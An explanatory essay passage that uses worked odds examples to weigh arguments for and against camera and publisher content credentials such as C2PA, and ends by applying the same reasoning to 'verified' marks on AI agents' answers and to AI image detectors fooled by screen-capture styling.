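Gregory has spent more than a decade arguing for cameras that can prove what they recorded. He works at WITNESS, a human rights organization, which began building its own capture tools about fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Poynter reports that politicians and even police have since learned to dismiss photos and videos as fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend.

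Suppose a witness's photograph is real, but an official's denial has led the public to put the odds of that at only 1 to 4. If fakers rarely obtain marks, a valid one raises the odds to 15 to 1 and restores the witness's credibility. If the public believes that the witness's side could forge a mark half the time, the odds rise only to about 1 to 3, and most people will still side with the official. An official can therefore discredit a signed photograph by persuading people that such forgeries are common, without showing that this one is forged.

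The quality of the design therefore matters to Gregory's argument. He calls Apple's approach "the most reliable yet seen for ensuring a photo shows reality". He also credits Apple with separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity, and with preparing for somebody to defeat the system. If signing at the sensor cut determined fakers' success rate from 50% to 5%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.2 to 12, and a valid signature would raise the witness's odds from 1:4 to 3:1. But the 5% is realistic only if Apple or somebody else also catches most recaptures.

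Gregory likes that an image either checks out or doesn't, with no probability attached. Signature checks do work that way, but the example shows that a yes-or-no check can still give weak evidence. *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which he helped write for WITNESS, had already asked what happens if checkmarks don't work, or if they "work too well".

Google starts its case for signing every Pixel photograph from the implied truth effect, in which people who see warnings on some content assume that everything without a warning is true. Labeling only AI images would therefore make unlabeled fakes more believable. Sorting media by proof of origin, as Lynch and Hanna propose, avoids this effect but creates the opposite risk, that people will assume anything without proof is false. In the example's casual case, 320 of the 518 unmarked images are genuine, so a reader who dismissed them all would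 be wrong about most of them.

Genuine images can also lose their credentials for ordinary reasons. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that a platform's re-encoding, a file conversion or a screenshot can remove them. The American Civil Liberties Union worries most about people whose images never had credentials. It asks whether a video of abuse by the authorities would be dismissed because the person who filmed it could not afford a signing device.

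The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that C2PA credentials become useful only when almost every camera signs by default and social media companies preserve them. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, he cites figures from FotoForensics, an image analysis site that processes 900,000 images a year. Only about 600 of them carry C2PA credentials, and nearly all of those are AI-generated. He expects companies to promote signing long before it works because it makes good "safety theater".

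He is right that a missing mark is weak evidence while marks are rare. If 0.1% of genuine images carried a camera mark, the odds that an unmarked image was genuine would be almost unchanged at 4 to 1. If 99% did, the odds would be about 25 to 1 that an unmarked image was fake, assuming casual fakers. But a valid mark can be useful even while marks are rare, because its strength as evidence depends on how much more common it is among genuine images than among fakes. If 1% of genuine images and 0.01% of fakes had one, that ratio would be 100, higher than the 60 in the main example.

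Near-universal signing would also make the ACLU's problem worse. Of the 1,000 images, 198 fakes and only eight genuine images would lack a mark. Readers would have good statistical grounds for doubting any unmarked image, including the video from somebody with an old phone. Signing would also do little about determined fakers, since a valid mark would raise the odds in contested cases only to about 8 to 1.

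Goedecke accepts that skilled people will defeat the system, but he thinks it could eventually stem the flow of AI content because most users won't be sophisticated enough to forge a mark. The example's casual case supports him, since 198 of 200 fakes there have no mark. He also advises skepticism toward unlikely-looking content even when it carries a camera credential. In the example, if a picture is so surprising that the odds of it being genuine are 1 to 9 before the check, a mark raises them to about 7 to 1 when the fakers are casual, but only to about 1 to 8 when they are determined.

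Other supporters of C2PA care less about the camera than about who published a picture. Suppose a known news agency's signature appears on 20% of genuine images and 1% of fakes, and that forging a camera's mark makes it no easier to forge the agency's. The agency's signature would then raise the odds that the picture in the contested case is genuine from 4.8 to 1 to 96 to 1. This argument is strong, because an agency can check a picture before signing it and has a reputation to lose. But it helps least with a witness in danger, the case where Gregory most wants help, because the witness may have no agency and may not be able to reveal a name.

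Buchanan, who forged the Pixel photograph, rejects the whole approach on Android, mainly because cheap hardware attacks make forgery possible and mostly can't be patched. He adds that even if there were no public software flaws, governments and phone forensics companies would have secret ones, and he worries most about forgery by them.

The contested case supports his argument. His argument also weakens the casual case, because the 1% figure is an assumption about how much skill a forgery takes. If ready-made software let one casual faker in ten get a mark, the odds would fall from 240:1 to 24:1. But his conclusion that signing cameras won't work is too broad, because 24:1 is still far better than 4:1, and most pictures that people check are not worth a government's attention.

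Defenders of C2PA also reply that it was never meant to certify truth. They are right about the standard, but readers who do not know this can still give a signature too much weight. The participants in Trattner and colleagues' study apparently did not know it, since they rated images as fairer because of a label.

### "Verified" marks on agents' answers

The same rule applies to a "verified" mark beside an AI agent's answer. The receipt behind the mark is strong evidence that a tool call took place (a high likelihood ratio), but almost no evidence that the page it returned is true (a ratio of about 1). In the supplier's case, a mark on the account number should not have changed anyone's opinion of whose account it was.

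No published experiment seems to have tested whether people give such marks too much weight, or whether AI models do when they read another agent's output. Feng and colleagues' results make it plausible that people do, but their participants were judging pictures in a social feed. An employee approving a payment may be more careful, or may be in a hurry.

The closest evidence on AI readers comes from images without any mark. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI models recognize AI-generated images in different styles. Compared with plain versions, commercial models' detection rate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the image looked like a camera copy and 11.1 points lower when it looked like a screen capture, but 9.4 points higher when it looked like a fax. The study attributes the drops to blur, odd perspective and screenshot frames, which give the models an innocent explanation for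 visual defects.

These models treated signs of capture as evidence that the content was real, a mistake similar to trusting a photograph of a television. Researchers could easily test whether the word "verified" would have the same effect by giving people and AI agents the same false answer with and without the word, and counting how often each group acts on the answer.
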